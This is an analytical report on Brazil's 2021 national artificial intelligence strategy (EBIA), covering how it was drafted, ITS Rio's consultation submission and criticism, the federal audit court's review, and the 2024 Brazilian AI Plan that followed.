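# Carlos Affonso Souza and ITS Rio on Brazil's 2021 artificial intelligence strategy (EBIA)

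## What was the EBIA, and who are Souza and ITS Rio?

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA, from the Portuguese *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*) is the federal government's April 2021 policy for encouraging and guiding the use of AI. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) wrote it and runs it. It groups 73 "strategic actions" under nine thematic "axes". The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a research institute, responded to the public consultation that preceded the strategy and later criticised the outcome.

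Carlos Affonso Souza is a director of the institute and a professor of law at Rio de Janeiro State University. According to his World Economic Forum profile, he also sits on the executive committee of the Global Network of Internet & Society Research Centers, which joins more than 100 centres and has projects on AI and inclusion. ITS Rio is also a member of the network. *Panorama regulatório de Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Archegas, Depieri and Drummond, 2022), the institute's overview of Brazilian rules that bear on AI, mentions the institute's earlier summary of 20 countries' national AI strategies and its submission to the EBIA consultation, which covered five of the nine axes. Souza did not co-write the overview.

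### How the ministry made the strategy

In March 2018, before work on the EBIA began, the government adopted a general strategy for digital transformation. One of its actions was to assess the social and economic effects of technologies such as AI, and to propose policies that would reduce the harm and increase the benefit. In 2019 the science ministry (MCTIC), which then also covered communications, took up this task, describing it in almost the same words.

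The laid-out edition of MCTI's *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2021) describes three steps in preparing the strategy. First, the ministry hired a consultancy through a technical cooperation project with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Academics and other researchers answered a questionnaire about how well they knew the field and their views on topics such as AI in health care and policing, ways to attract companies that would do research in Brazil, and ethical principles. Second, the ministry compared policies at home and abroad. The themes it found in other countries' strategies are close to the ones it ended up with: research, skills and the future of work, industry, ethical standards, data and digital infrastructure, AI in government, and social welfare.

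The public consultation then ran on Participa.br, a federal website, from 12 December 2019 to 3 March 2020. Each axis had its own page with a short introduction and some discussion points, most of them questions. The ministry reported about 1,000 contributions. Antunes and Vicentin counted 908 in *Análise da Consulta Pública sobre Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, a University of Campinas study that drew partly on a table compiled by ITS Rio. The axis on legislation and ethics received 28% of these contributions. Individuals who gave no organisation sent nearly 40% of the total, and government bodies sent two contributions.

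The minister, Marcos Pontes, signed Ordinance 4.617, which created the strategy, on 6 April 2021. It appeared in the Official Gazette on 9 April, according to the MCTI daily bulletin *Ministro Marcos Pontes celebra 60 anos do voo de Yuri Gagarin* (2021). The ordinance gives the strategy's purposes and the ministry's duties, and the strategy itself is in an annex.

Three months later, on 13 July, Pontes signed a second ordinance, number 4.979, which replaced that entire annex. One of its two articles makes the replacement, and the other brings it into force. Neither lists the differences between the April and July texts.

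### What the document contains

In the July text, MCTI (2021) gives the strategy one general aim, to increase the development and use of AI so as to advance science and solve concrete problems in Brazil. Six objectives follow:

- contribute to ethical principles for responsible AI
- promote sustained investment in research and development
- remove barriers to innovation
- train professionals
- stimulate Brazilian AI innovation in an international setting
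- promote cooperation between public bodies, private bodies, industry and research centres

The ministry describes these as a starting point, which it may later break down into more specific actions.

The ministry took its principles from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies whose 2019 recommendation on AI Brazil had joined. The five principles are inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability, meaning that those who build and operate AI systems answer for how they work. The ministry also borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

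The EBIA presents a general diagnosis before its axes, and most of it is unflattering. Brazil spent 1.27% of its GDP on research and development, compared with an OECD average of 2.39%. In an international index of how well countries produce, attract and keep talent, Brazil had fallen from 49th in 2014 to 80th of 132.

Three of the nine axes are cross-cutting, meaning they apply to every use of AI. The other six, which the ministry calls vertical, each cover one field.

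| Axis | Type | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation, regulation and ethical use | Cross-cutting | 12 | Map legal and regulatory barriers to AI development |
| AI governance | Cross-cutting | 15 | Create a Brazilian AI observatory |
| International aspects | Cross-cutting | 4 | Encourage Brazilian companies to export AI systems |
| Qualifications for a digital future | Vertical | 9 | Expand degree courses related to AI |
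| Workforce and training | Vertical | 6 | Encourage technology specialists to stay in Brazil |
| Research, development, innovation and entrepreneurship | Vertical | 7 | Define priority areas for AI investment |
| Application in productive sectors | Vertical | 4 | Build networks between technology start-ups and smaller firms |
| Application in government | Vertical | 10 | Use AI in at least 12 federal public services by 2022 |
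| Public security | Vertical | 6 | Set up supervision of AI in public security |

That makes 73 actions, and MCTI's *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, a set of ministry slides, has the same figures axis by axis.

Each chapter opens with several pages on the state of affairs in Brazil and abroad and closes with a bulleted list of actions. In the public security chapter, for example, the ministry cites a survey that found 47 reported uses of facial recognition in Brazil since 2011, 13 of them for public security. It also cites a study of 151 people whom police in four states arrested with the help of the technology between March and October 2019. The researchers had information on race for 42 of them, and 90.5% of those were black or brown. The ministry then discusses safeguards: guidance for regulators, independent supervision, technical standards, a dedicated data protection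 law, and regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a product under a regulator's supervision and avoid penalties if they meet minimum safety conditions.

The six actions address most of this. They call for supervisory mechanisms, data protection impact reports before an agency starts AI monitoring, effective ways for people under surveillance to respond, reports with statistics and results, a law on data protection in public security, and a sandbox for this field.

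The ministry was cautious about AI regulation in general. It wanted more study of AI's effects in different sectors first, and to avoid rules that might needlessly limit innovation. If Brazil did regulate, the ministry thought it should build on existing law, rely on principles and outcomes, weigh risks against benefits for the individual, and assess AI's impact in context.

### What a ministerial ordinance can and cannot do

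An ordinance (*portaria*) is an act that a minister issues on his own authority. It ranks below a decree, which the president signs, and below a statute, which Congress must pass.

MCTI's *Portaria nº 4.578, de 22 de março de 2021* (2021), a new ministry rule on documents of this kind, came into force five days before Pontes signed the EBIA. Under Article 8, the minister creates research and innovation policies, and the strategies that belong to them, "within this Ministry". Article 9 requires any ordinance on a theme that MCTI shares with other parts of government to state clearly where MCTI's powers end, to avoid conflicts over who is in charge. The EBIA ordinances fit this scheme because, as Archegas and colleagues note, both give duties to MCTI itself.

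The federal government's digital strategy for 2020 to 2022 had a stronger legal basis, a presidential decree of 28 April 2020. The decree requires federal bodies to write a digital transformation plan, a master plan for information technology and an open data plan. The target of 12 public services with AI by 2022 also comes from the decree, and MCTI copied it into the EBIA. The decree made other ministries answerable for the target, which MCTI's ordinance alone could not have done because one minister has no authority to give orders to another.

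This matters because many of the 73 actions fall outside a science ministry's remit. One is to consider updating the national school curriculum, which is the education ministry's responsibility. The data protection law for public security needs a vote in Congress. In such cases MCTI could propose and coordinate, and it set up a governance committee to do so. According to MCTI's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), the committee consisted of the ministry, a network of AI innovation centres it supports, and invited institutions. It first met on 7 May 2021 and on 1 July approved nine subcommittees, one for each axis. ABES, an association of software companies, coordinated the subcommittee on regulation, which included the foreign and economy ministries. The watchdog group Transparência Brasil coordinated the one on public security, with the justice ministry as its alternate.

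An ordinance does not create money either. Federal spending in Brazil must be included in the annual budget law, which Congress passes. A minister can, however, direct funds that his ministry already has. Under the March 2021 rule, the ministry's policies are to guide spending from the national fund for scientific and technological development where that applies. In the EBIA's chapter on research, the ministry suggested steering more of this fund towards AI. The strategy includes no amount for any of its 73 actions.

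The ministry did have money for AI at the time, in separate programmes. *Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial*, a presentation to Congress by Gontijo, the ministry's director for digital innovation, listed R$11 million for a scheme to support up to 100 start-ups and R$40 million for up to eight applied research centres. He also expected the innovation network to bring in about R$140 million of investment in research and development. The R$40 million would give each of eight centres R$1 million a year for five years. The ministry's other slides gave a figure of R$160 million for the centres, which assumes that all eight run for ten years and that companies match the public money.

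### Strategy and plan

In ordinary policy language, a strategy sets a direction and some priorities, while a plan sets tasks, each with someone responsible, a date and a source of money. For example, a strategy can list the AI observatory in the governance axis simply as a goal. A plan would also name the host institution and give an opening date and a budget line.

The March 2021 rule separates strategy from plan in much the same way. The minister issues the strategy. The ministry's secretariats and the bodies attached to it then draw up action plans, programmes and projects, each within its own remit, and the minister approves them and ranks them by priority. The EBIA's wording fits that sequence, since the ministry left more specific actions for later and called the strategy a living document that it would have to monitor, evaluate and adjust as the technology changed. The OECD had used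 the terms similarly in 2018, when it advised Brazil to add an action plan for AI and other new technologies in public services to its digital transformation strategy. The government also used the word "plan" for the Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA), which it presented in July 2024 with actions, targets and funding.

Eduardo Magrani defined "strategy" more strictly. In *Tendências nacionais e internacionais em Estratégias de Inteligência Artificial* (2021), an article from the law firm Demarest, he listed what he thought a document needs to be called a strategy: goals and concrete action plans, indicators of success, a division of responsibilities between institutions, deadlines, periodic review and governance bodies. Magrani expected the strategy itself to contain the action plans, whereas under the ministry's rule others write them afterwards.

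## What did Souza and ITS Rio say about the strategy?

Souza does not appear to have published an assessment of the EBIA, but ITS Rio gave its views twice. In March 2020, at the end of the public consultation, the institute sent the ministry a 35-page submission with no individual author named. In May 2021, seven weeks after Pontes signed the strategy, the institute's executive director, Fabro Steibel, told a business magazine that the document was not a strategy. The submission had asked for very little of what Steibel later found missing.

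### The submission of March 2020

ITS Rio's *Contribuições para a Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2020) consists of ten contributions. Eight answer questions from the ministry's consultation pages, and two are general comments. Four of the ten concern legislation and ethics, three concern research and innovation, and there is one each on international aspects, the workforce and AI in government.

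Most of the material came from the institute's earlier survey of 20 national strategies. In eight of the ten contributions, the institute said it would focus on sharing what those strategies contained. Much of the submission is therefore a summary of other countries' AI policies, and advice for Brazil appears mainly at the end of some answers.

ITS Rio's clearest recommendation was that the EBIA take its ethical principles from the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, which Congress had passed in 2018 and which was due to take effect in August 2020. It argued that transparency, accountability, security and non-discrimination suit AI systems in general, including those that collect no data about people. If a system does collect such data, the law's other principles, such as purpose, necessity and data quality, would apply too.

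To support this, the institute cited *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2020 study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, its partner in the network of research centres. The study grouped principles from documents around the world under eight headings. ITS Rio pointed out that the LGPD already contained four of them (privacy, accountability, transparency and explainability, and non-discrimination). It tied a fifth, the promotion of human values, to human dignity in Brazil's constitution. An AI strategy based on the study would have started from principles that Brazilian law already recognised. The ministry took its list from the OECD, although the two lists overlap a good deal.

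The institute also wanted the principles to prevent harm rather than correct it afterwards. Developers would build in safeguards while designing a product, and diverse teams would help them avoid bias.

### When to legislate, and who should supervise

The ministry had asked whether Brazil should pass a general AI law or update existing laws where needed. ITS Rio answered that the strategy should come first. It would show which sectors AI affected most, and the government could then work out what legislation they needed. Any new provision should meet three conditions:

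- existing law is silent on the issue
- there is clear evidence that new wording is necessary
- the technology has developed far enough for people to understand the effects of adopting it

The institute's worry was that Congress would otherwise legislate on speculation, unfounded fears or fanciful ideas about AI.

These conditions are demanding because a proposal has to meet all of them. Police use of facial recognition is a useful test case. It largely meets the first condition because the LGPD exempts public security. The arrest figures that the ministry later cited in the EBIA are at least some evidence that it meets the second. The third is harder to judge, and the institute did not explain who would decide whether it was met or how much understanding would be enough.

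ITS Rio reported that France, Germany, Mexico and India favoured dedicated AI legislation because the technology changes quickly and has unusual social effects. It did not answer this case for acting early, and treated the unsettled state of the technology as a reason to wait. The ministry ended up close to the institute's position, as the EBIA also calls for more study before regulation.

The institute was more tentative about a specialised authority for AI. In its first contribution, it noted that the Harvard study had found repeated calls for a new body to set standards and good practice, and it thought the Brazilian strategy should give guidance along those lines. In the third, it described a debate in several countries about an authority that would supervise and advise on the ethical use of AI, much as a data protection authority does for personal data. The authority would include a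 council of experts from different fields. In the tenth, the institute said a competent authority could help spread AI in public services.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy*, Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça, researchers from the law school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), count ITS Rio among the respondents who suggested regulatory bodies, specific authorities or the use of existing structures. They cite the third contribution, but that passage mostly reports what other countries were discussing. The first contribution is better evidence of a recommendation, though in it the institute did not say what powers the authority should have or whether Brazil's data protection authority could take on the job.

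### Research, skills and a role in the region

ITS Rio reported that Germany, France, Canada, China and England each planned several research centres of excellence. Their governments thought a single centre might not serve different scientific, social and economic needs, and that several could also help develop poorer or more remote regions.

ITS Rio also warned about relying on foreign multinationals. Their subsidiaries bring jobs, but the institute thought these gains were small compared with what a country could earn if its own companies and researchers held the patents. Universities also struggle to match the pay and conditions that companies offer. One German response was to let researchers work in both academia and industry or move between them. ITS Rio offered this example as inspiration and did not recommend a Brazilian version, though the ministry could have turned it into a measure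 for keeping specialists in Brazil.

ITS Rio was more direct about foreign policy, seeing an "excellent opportunity" for Brazil to lead a Latin American strategy or join wider cooperation in the Global South. Mexico and India had both said in their plans that they wanted to lead AI cooperation in the Global South, but little had come of it. As a possible precedent, the institute described a May 2018 declaration in which Nordic and Baltic ministers agreed to work together on skills, access to data, ethical guidelines and technical standards, and to avoid unnecessary regulation.

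### Foreign targets, but none for Brazil

The submission includes plenty of foreign commitments with numbers attached:

- The South Korean government planned at least six new AI schools by 2022 to train 5,000 specialists, made up of 1,400 researchers and 3,600 data managers. A separate scheme would train 600 people for immediate needs.
- The French government wanted to double the number of students with AI training within five years.
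- China had announced 50 new AI faculties, institutes or research centres, and a five-year programme to train 500 instructors and 5,000 leading students.
- The Danish government promised to identify five public-sector datasets in 2020 and 2021 that it could open to companies and researchers.
- The British government had put £9 million into a new centre for data ethics.

ITS Rio proposed no equivalent for Brazil. It did not ask for a specific number of graduates, a deadline or a budget, or ask the ministry to set any.

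The institute also said little about priorities. None of the ten contributions was for the consultation's separate section on "priorities and objectives". Two of the questions that the institute did answer also invited it to choose priorities. One was which fields most urgently needed new rules, with public security, autonomous vehicles and health care as examples. The institute did not rank any fields. It listed sectors that other governments had picked, some American cases and three Brazilian measures that were already relevant to AI: the national plan for the Internet of Things, the 2014 internet law and the LGPD.

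The other question was where AI could best solve problems in public administration. Most of the answer was again about other countries. For Brazil, the institute mentioned software already used to identify precedents and repetitive cases in the courts, and tools already used to map competing companies in public tenders to prevent fraud.

But the institute had said that it was there to share comparative research and that choosing among the options was the ministry's job. In its introduction, ITS Rio also described the consultation as a first stage for raising and answering questions, which may explain the lack of targets. Goals and programmes would follow with "a national plan".

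That sentence has two possible meanings. If the "plan" was a separate document that would follow the strategy, the institute had accepted in 2020 that the EBIA would have no targets, and Steibel's complaint a year later looks like a change of position. If the "plan" was the strategy itself, the two statements are consistent, because the goals should have appeared in the EBIA. The second meaning fits the institute's vocabulary better, since the submission uses "plan" and "strategy" interchangeably throughout for other countries' documents, including Germany's. The sentence alone does not settle the question, but under either meaning the institute was describing the process, not recommending a delay in setting goals.

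### Steibel's criticism in May 2021

Nunes (2021) interviewed Steibel, the lawyer Eduardo Magrani and several people from technology companies for *Estratégia Brasileira para IA é um passo importante, mas já chega precisando*, published in the magazine Época Negócios on 28 May 2021. She reported that Steibel thought the document fell far short of what it should have covered, such as deadlines, priorities and investments. She quoted him as calling it "very generic", not "at a level of execution" and "not strategy", and as saying that he could not tell from it where to allocate resources.

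Souza judged the strategy by whether institutions could act on it. For example, one of the EBIA's actions is to define priority areas for AI investment. A university or development bank can't move money or staff in response, because it doesn't know which areas the government will choose.

Steibel also complained that he found nothing of Brazil's reality or potential in the document. Nunes does not report which Brazilian strengths Steibel had in mind. Magrani, who agreed with him, was more specific in the same article. He said India had set out to supply software to the world market, and he saw no comparable advantage for Brazil in the EBIA.

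The same complaint could apply to much of the institute's own submission, which has far more about Germany, China and Mexico than about Brazil. Steibel could still be right, because a respondent can reasonably send a survey of foreign practice, while a government that publishes a national strategy has to decide what suits the country. But ITS Rio had not sent the ministry a detailed Brazilian programme, so the ministry had not ignored one from the institute.

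Steibel was talking about the April text, which MCTI had not yet replaced, and the ministry's governance committee had only just begun to meet.

Steibel made this criticism in a magazine interview, not in an institutional paper, but he spoke as executive director, so it is fair to connect his view with the institute. Nunes at one point calls him simply "the director of ITS", which could also describe Souza, but all the remarks from the institute in her article are Steibel's.

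### The strategies he preferred

Steibel mainly compared the EBIA with Brazil's strategy for the Internet of Things, the connection of everyday objects and machines to the internet so that they can collect and exchange data. The science ministry had prepared that strategy, which Nunes dates to 2016, with BNDES, the national development bank. "That, yes, is a strategy," Steibel told her. He thought it was very well made and said the ministry could have used it as a reference for the EBIA.

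The article gives few reasons for his preference, but the 2019 decree establishing the Internet of Things plan suggests some. It named health care, cities, industry and rural areas as settings the ministry had to include among its priorities. It also created a body to oversee the plan, and Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça contrast this with the EBIA ordinance, which left the ministry to set up governance arrangements later. The Internet of Things decree therefore showed where the government meant to concentrate and who would monitor the work, both of which Steibel's test requires.

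Steibel acknowledged to Nunes that the Internet of Things plan, his model for a strategy that could be executed, had not yet been effectively implemented. This weakens the comparison, so it supports only a narrower point. Priorities and a responsible body make it possible to carry out a strategy and to notice when nobody does, but the government would still need the money and the political will.

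For his German example, Steibel said that the country's strategy had "a very good part" on teaching related to AI. Nunes does not describe it further, but the institute had covered the subject in its submission. The German government planned to include basic knowledge of AI in the syllabus of various subjects and to pay for digital infrastructure in every school, including vocational schools. According to Nunes, Germany had also announced €3 billion for AI over five years. The EBIA did not specify any funding for its aims.

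Steibel praised Scandinavia's attention to sustainability. The submission contains little about AI and the environment in those countries. Its nearest example is Denmark's promise on public datasets, which could include environmental and climate data. Steibel may have meant sustainability as an example of a theme Brazil could have made its own, but the article reports only his praise.

### Fabio Rua's defence

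Fabio Rua, who directed government relations and regulatory affairs for IBM in Latin America, was less critical in the same article. He agreed that the strategy had taken too long, a delay that Nunes put at three years, but said the result met expectations. He saw the EBIA as the start of a long process and expected it to evolve. He said the ministry could have structured it better, but "what is in it is what needs to be there".

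Rua did not dispute the facts behind Steibel's criticism. Nunes does not report him pointing to a deadline or budget that Steibel had overlooked, and Rua, like Steibel, praised the Internet of Things plan. But Rua thought a first document only had to cover the right subjects and the detail could follow, while Steibel thought it could not yet be called a strategy without that detail. Rua's position is close to the ministry's description of the EBIA as a living document, and whether he was right depends on what the ministry did next.

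IBM, the University of São Paulo and the state's research foundation, FAPESP, had set up an AI research centre that opened in October 2020 with funding guaranteed for ten years. With its own research programme and money already in place, IBM had less need of government guidance on where to invest, though this does not discredit Rua's opinion.

Rua was wrong to say that Brazil was the only country in Latin America with such a strategy. ITS Rio had discussed Mexico's 2018 strategy at length a year before his claim, including its plans to bring computational thinking into schools, support start-ups and help very small firms to go online. The next Mexican government did not take that strategy forward, but even if Rua meant only strategies still in force, Colombia had adopted a national policy on digital transformation and AI in November 2019.

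The error weakens his suggestion that Brazil could lead the region because it had moved first. The institute had argued that the role of regional leader was open because Mexico had said it wanted to lead but had not yet acted on this, and that argument did not depend on Brazil having moved first.

Rua also told Nunes that an AI strategy should involve not only the science ministry but all the ministries whose fields the technology would strongly affect, such as education, labour and agriculture. This supports the critics more than his own conclusion. As a ministerial ordinance, the EBIA could not bind the other ministries.

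## Was the strategy as vague as its critics said?

The strategy was mostly as vague as its critics said. The first critics, including Steibel, read the April 2021 version, but the July version that replaced it has the main gaps they described. Only one of its 73 actions has both a number and a date, and none has a budget or names the body that should carry it out. The critics were less justified in suggesting that the ministry had ignored ethics or Brazil's circumstances, and some of them wrote before the governance committee had done any work.

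### The wording of the actions

Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça, the FGV researchers, thought the EBIA looked more like a "letter of intent" than a practical plan. They argued that some of its "actions" are really aims. One is to encourage transparency about AI systems and promote respect for human rights, democratic values and diversity, an action they thought belonged in a letter of principles. Another is to "facilitate" access to open government data. Developers also need that data to be well structured and of good quality, so the researchers wanted the ministry to explain what it would do.

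In 26 of the strategy's 73 actions, the main verb is stimulate, encourage, promote or foster. An official could carry out many of these by holding a seminar. Other actions are more definite, such as creating an AI observatory. The ministry also wanted public tenders to require ethical AI, and suggested setting a maximum false-positive rate for facial recognition, which is how often the software matches a face to the wrong person. An agency could write that maximum into a contract, but the ministry did not say what it should be.

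The ministry postponed other decisions by listing them as actions. MCTI wrote in the introduction that part of the strategy's purpose was to identify priority areas, yet defining those areas is one of the 73 actions. So is defining general and sector-specific indicators. In the chapter on industry, the ministry wrote that investment programmes should set specific objectives and indicators of success, but it did not apply that standard to its own list of actions.

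Magrani's criticism was broader. In *A EBIA é uma estratégia sem estratégia, diz Eduardo Magrani* (Paiva, 2021), an interview published nine days after Pontes signed the EBIA, he called it "a strategy without a strategy". He saw a collage of international analyses with very little about Brazil, and suggested high-tech farming and smart cities as strengths to build on. In the July text, the ministry did mention Brazil's existing advantages in agriculture, livestock, mining and petrochemicals, and thought AI policy might follow the Internet of Things plan's choice of priority sectors. But it did little with these ideas. The only action that mentions farming gives it as an example of a sector that needs indicators.

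Some of Magrani's other points don't hold up as well. He told Paiva that India was betting on hardware, but six weeks later Época Negócios reported him as saying that India aimed to supply software. He also complained that the EBIA lacked the minimum ethical principles that most international frameworks agree on, but the July text has the OECD's five principles and a list of eight international documents on the subject. He was more convincing when he said the ministry had not explained how it would put ethical safeguards into practice.

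Both Magrani and the FGV researchers thought the ministry had made poor use of the public consultation. Magrani said the ministry had not clearly told respondents what became of their suggestions. Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça gave two examples of contributions that were more detailed than the final text. The technology trade association Brasscom had pointed to Singapore's framework for AI governance, and the research group Data Privacy Brasil had pointed to the 2018 Toronto Declaration on discrimination in machine learning. The July text includes both documents, but it describes the first in just one sentence and only lists the second.

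The FGV researchers also objected to the substance of the public security chapter. The ministry had taken its count of facial recognition projects from a study by the Igarapé Institute, a think tank, without clearly reporting the study's conclusion that video surveillance does little to reduce crime. The ministry did include some evidence, in a footnote, that the technology performs poorly. It reported that cameras at a 2019 street carnival in Bahia captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts, fewer than 4% of which led police to make an arrest or execute a warrant. None of the six actions addresses whether police should use the technology at all.

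### One action in detail: training teachers

One action in the education axis reads, in full, "set up technology training programmes for teachers and educators". The chapter's rationale is that Brazilian schools rarely teach digital skills and that teachers need continuing training to teach them, but it has no figures on how many teachers already have such training. The ministry's monitoring report, written by the governance committee's staff, later added some detail.

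| What a plan needs | EBIA, July 2021 | MCTI's monitoring report |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | None | Brasscom, as coordinator |
| Deadline | None | None, but a priority for 2022 |
| Budget | None | None |
| Starting value | None | None |
| Indicators | None | Five, including the number of workshops, courses and teachers attending company courses |
| Target | None | None |

The new indicators would be hard to use. If 5,000 teachers took company courses in 2022, the ministry could not tell whether that was an improvement, because it had no earlier figure, or whether it was enough, because it had no target. The indicators also count activity, so they would not show whether teachers had learned anything.

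Brasscom was an odd choice to run the teacher-training action. It could bring companies together and promote their courses, but state and municipal governments run most Brazilian schools and employ their teachers. The education ministry, which could have worked with those governments, is not among the listed participants in the education subcommittee. The ministry was preparing its own online course to introduce teachers to AI, but MCTI listed that course under the digital literacy action. The only related project listed under teacher training is Microsoft's training site for educators.

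The one action with both a number and a date, to use AI in at least 12 federal public services by 2022, fared worse. Magrani had already complained that the government had not named the bodies responsible or a budget. The subcommittee on AI in government then proposed replacing the target with a commitment to "stimulate" the adoption of AI in the federal administration. It suggested several indicators, such as annual growth in adoption and the number of services using AI, but left the figures as "XX". The rewording would have removed the EBIA's only measurable commitment, though it would not have changed the presidential decree from which the target came.

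### The audit court's review

The federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), reached similar conclusions. Its summary sheet, *Utilização de Inteligência Artificial na Administração Pública Federal*, describes a 2021 study of how federal bodies used AI, how auditors might use it, and how far the government had got with developing and implementing the EBIA. The court used an online questionnaire and interviews to collect information from 263 organisations, including the intelligence agency, the space agency and the health insurance regulator. The full court ruled on the case on 25 May 2022, in Acórdão 1139/2022, according to the notice it sent to a regional labour court (TCU, 2022).

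Global Government Forum's *Brazil’s national AI strategy is unachievable, government study finds* (2022) reported that the court judged the EBIA's objectives not to be specific, measurable or achievable, and found that this compromised its implementation. The court found no clear indicators or targets, no timeframe and no structure for monitoring and evaluation. It also found that the ministry had not explained how its policies would act on the causes of the problems it wanted to solve. The court warned that nobody could properly analyse the results without baseline values showing the situation at the start.

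One of the EBIA's objectives is to remove barriers to AI innovation. The ministry did not say which barriers or how many, so nobody could tell when it had met the objective. The word "unachievable" in the article's headline could give the wrong impression, though, because the government could certainly remove some barriers.

The court was right about the missing baselines, although the ministry had some of the figures it needed. The EBIA reports that a national database of researchers' CVs listed 4,429 AI specialists in October 2019, and it cites an estimate that women made up 14% of the country's AI professionals. One of its actions is to encourage more diverse development teams. The ministry could have used the 14% as a baseline for that action and set a higher target for a later year, but it mentioned the figure only in the background discussion.

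The survey provided a baseline for the use of AI in government. According to Global Government Forum, 100 of the 263 organisations (38%) had no plans to use AI in their work or services. A third (33.5%) had begun discussing it, but only speculatively, and about 8% had put projects into practice. Nearly half (48%) offered their staff no AI training.

The court also found that many of the organisations still at the discussion stage did not know what AI could do for them. The ministry, by contrast, had described eight AI systems in federal bodies in the EBIA and concluded that the public sector already had a broad understanding of the opportunities. But three of the eight belonged to the audit court, and the others to two high courts, the federal comptroller and the federal prosecution service. These bodies were some of the most advanced users of AI, so they were not representative of the rest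 of government.

The court suggested that the ministry use the report to improve the EBIA but made no formal recommendations, which Global Government Forum attributed to "restrictions". The ruling also provided for a follow-up study of how the government was implementing the strategy. In that study, TCU (2024) set out to assess the government's initiatives and warn of risks to the EBIA, including any that might come from the bills to regulate AI. The court then publicised the results and closed the case.

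### The ministry's governance committee

Rua, the IBM executive, had expected the ministry to fill in the detail later, and it did fill in some. The ministry had promised constant review. Its governance committee met four times in 2021 and adopted internal rules in September. Its nine subcommittees reported 29 meetings, 12 of them on research and innovation. They found coordinators for most of the actions, chose which to start with, and proposed indicators and new wording. Critics who wrote in April and May could not have known about most of this.

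The committee was weak because it lacked authority. Most of the organisations leading the subcommittees represented companies or research institutes. A trade association can organise meetings and draft guidance, but it cannot change how a ministry works or spends its money. The justice ministry was the only ministry in a coordinating role, and it was an alternate. The subcommittee on AI in government postponed six of its ten actions until it had spoken to the economy ministry's digital government secretariat.

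The audit court found that the governance structures were "not formally institutionalised". The committee had its own rules, but the monitoring report cites no decree or separate ordinance establishing it or requiring other ministries to cooperate with it. The ministry also set no timetable for the review it had promised. Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça had asked how often the ministry would check progress and when it would need to rewrite the strategy, but neither the July text nor the monitoring report contains an answer.

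Some of the proposed indicators would not have helped much either. All six public security actions have the same indicator, the percentage of each initiative completed. Nobody could calculate that percentage for a task such as "establish dialogue with the security forces" without first deciding what would count as finished.

### New work or existing work?

Most of the monitoring report's long chapter on "progress" with the strategic actions describes things the subcommittees wanted to do, such as mapping existing courses, creating networks and holding workshops. The conclusion lists 20 priorities for 2022. The report covers events up to December 2021, but its cover is dated December 2022, so either the ministry released its priorities when the year was almost over or the date is a mistake.

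Many of the projects it mentions did not originate with the EBIA. To interest more girls in science and technology, for example, the education subcommittee proposed repeating funding calls from 2013 and 2018. The industry subcommittee wrote that work to support new AI start-ups was already taking place "on other fronts". It also suggested leaving another action, a public-private body to promote smart industries, to existing groups working on cities, industry and farming. The ministry had begun work on its eight applied AI research centres before it published the strategy.

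The subcommittees were open about this, usually listing such projects as "related" or "under way". Linking them could also have been useful. The EBIA mentions six existing policies and programmes relevant to AI, including the digital transformation strategy, the Internet of Things plan and a scheme for school internet access, but it does not explain how they should work together or which should have priority. The monitoring report lists related policies under many actions but adds little on either point.

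The AI observatory is the best example of a result that the strategy may have produced. The EBIA mentioned it in a single line. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee and NIC.br, which carries out the committee's decisions, then led the subcommittee responsible, which made the observatory its priority. The subcommittee listed possible data sources and what to monitor, from AI use in industry and medicine to courses and jobs. The observatory opened in 2024. NIC.br already ran national surveys of technology use and might have started something similar anyway, but in this case, at least, a result can be traced back to an action in the strategy.

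### Monitoring in other countries

Brazil was one of many countries that published a strategy without targets. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, noted that most national AI strategies are aspirational and lack a detailed roadmap or a way to track progress. In the European Union, only Finland, France and Hungary had set performance indicators, and Canada and South Korea were among the few countries elsewhere that had done so. Canada adopted the first national AI strategy in 2017 but did not release a progress report until 2023. The Brazilian ministry was quicker, though its report on the 2021 strategy did not appear until December 2022.

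Pelissari and colleagues had advised on a revision of the EBIA, so they knew the strategy well but were not fully independent of it. They started with 56 possible indicators from CGEE, a research organisation linked to the ministry, compared them with those in other countries' strategies, and arrived at 30 that Brazil could feasibly collect. They also found that some indicators common abroad did not fit the EBIA's themes well, which suggested gaps in the strategy. The revision supports the ministry's description of the EBIA as a living document, but specialists were still working out how to measure its actions years after the ministry published them.

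Brazil had better strategies to draw on in 2021. Argentina's 2019 plan had 79 actions and more than 70 indicators. The science ministry, which issued EBIA, had also issued Brazil's 2018 digital transformation strategy. Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça pointed out that the 2018 strategy had measurable benchmarks for each of its nine axes.

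## Did the Brazilian AI Plan supply what was missing?

The Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA) supplied some of what was missing. Unlike the EBIA, it has a budget of R$23 billion, targets for many of its actions, and a working group that includes other ministries. But more than half of the money is credit, the published plan omits the targets for individual actions, and a Senate review in December 2025 still found no formal division of responsibilities. ITS Rio argued in 2025 that the plan would clash with the AI bill in Congress.

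### From the revision to the plan

In December 2023 the ministry began revising the EBIA and gave the work to CGEE, the research organisation linked to it. A CGEE director, Penna (2025), told the Senate in *O Ecossistema Brasileiro de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial* that the revision was meant to fix the strategy's deficiencies. CGEE was still working on it in March 2024, when President Lula asked the National Council for Science and Technology, which advises him, for an ambitious AI plan.

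The council and the ministry took four months to write the plan. Valadares, head of the ministry's digital innovation department, says in the presentation *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* that they held six workshops with 300 participants from 117 institutions, and that the council submitted 289 proposals. Lula received the plan in July 2024, but the final version took almost another year. *Final Version* (2025), an announcement by the national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC) dated 16 June 2025, described it as recent.

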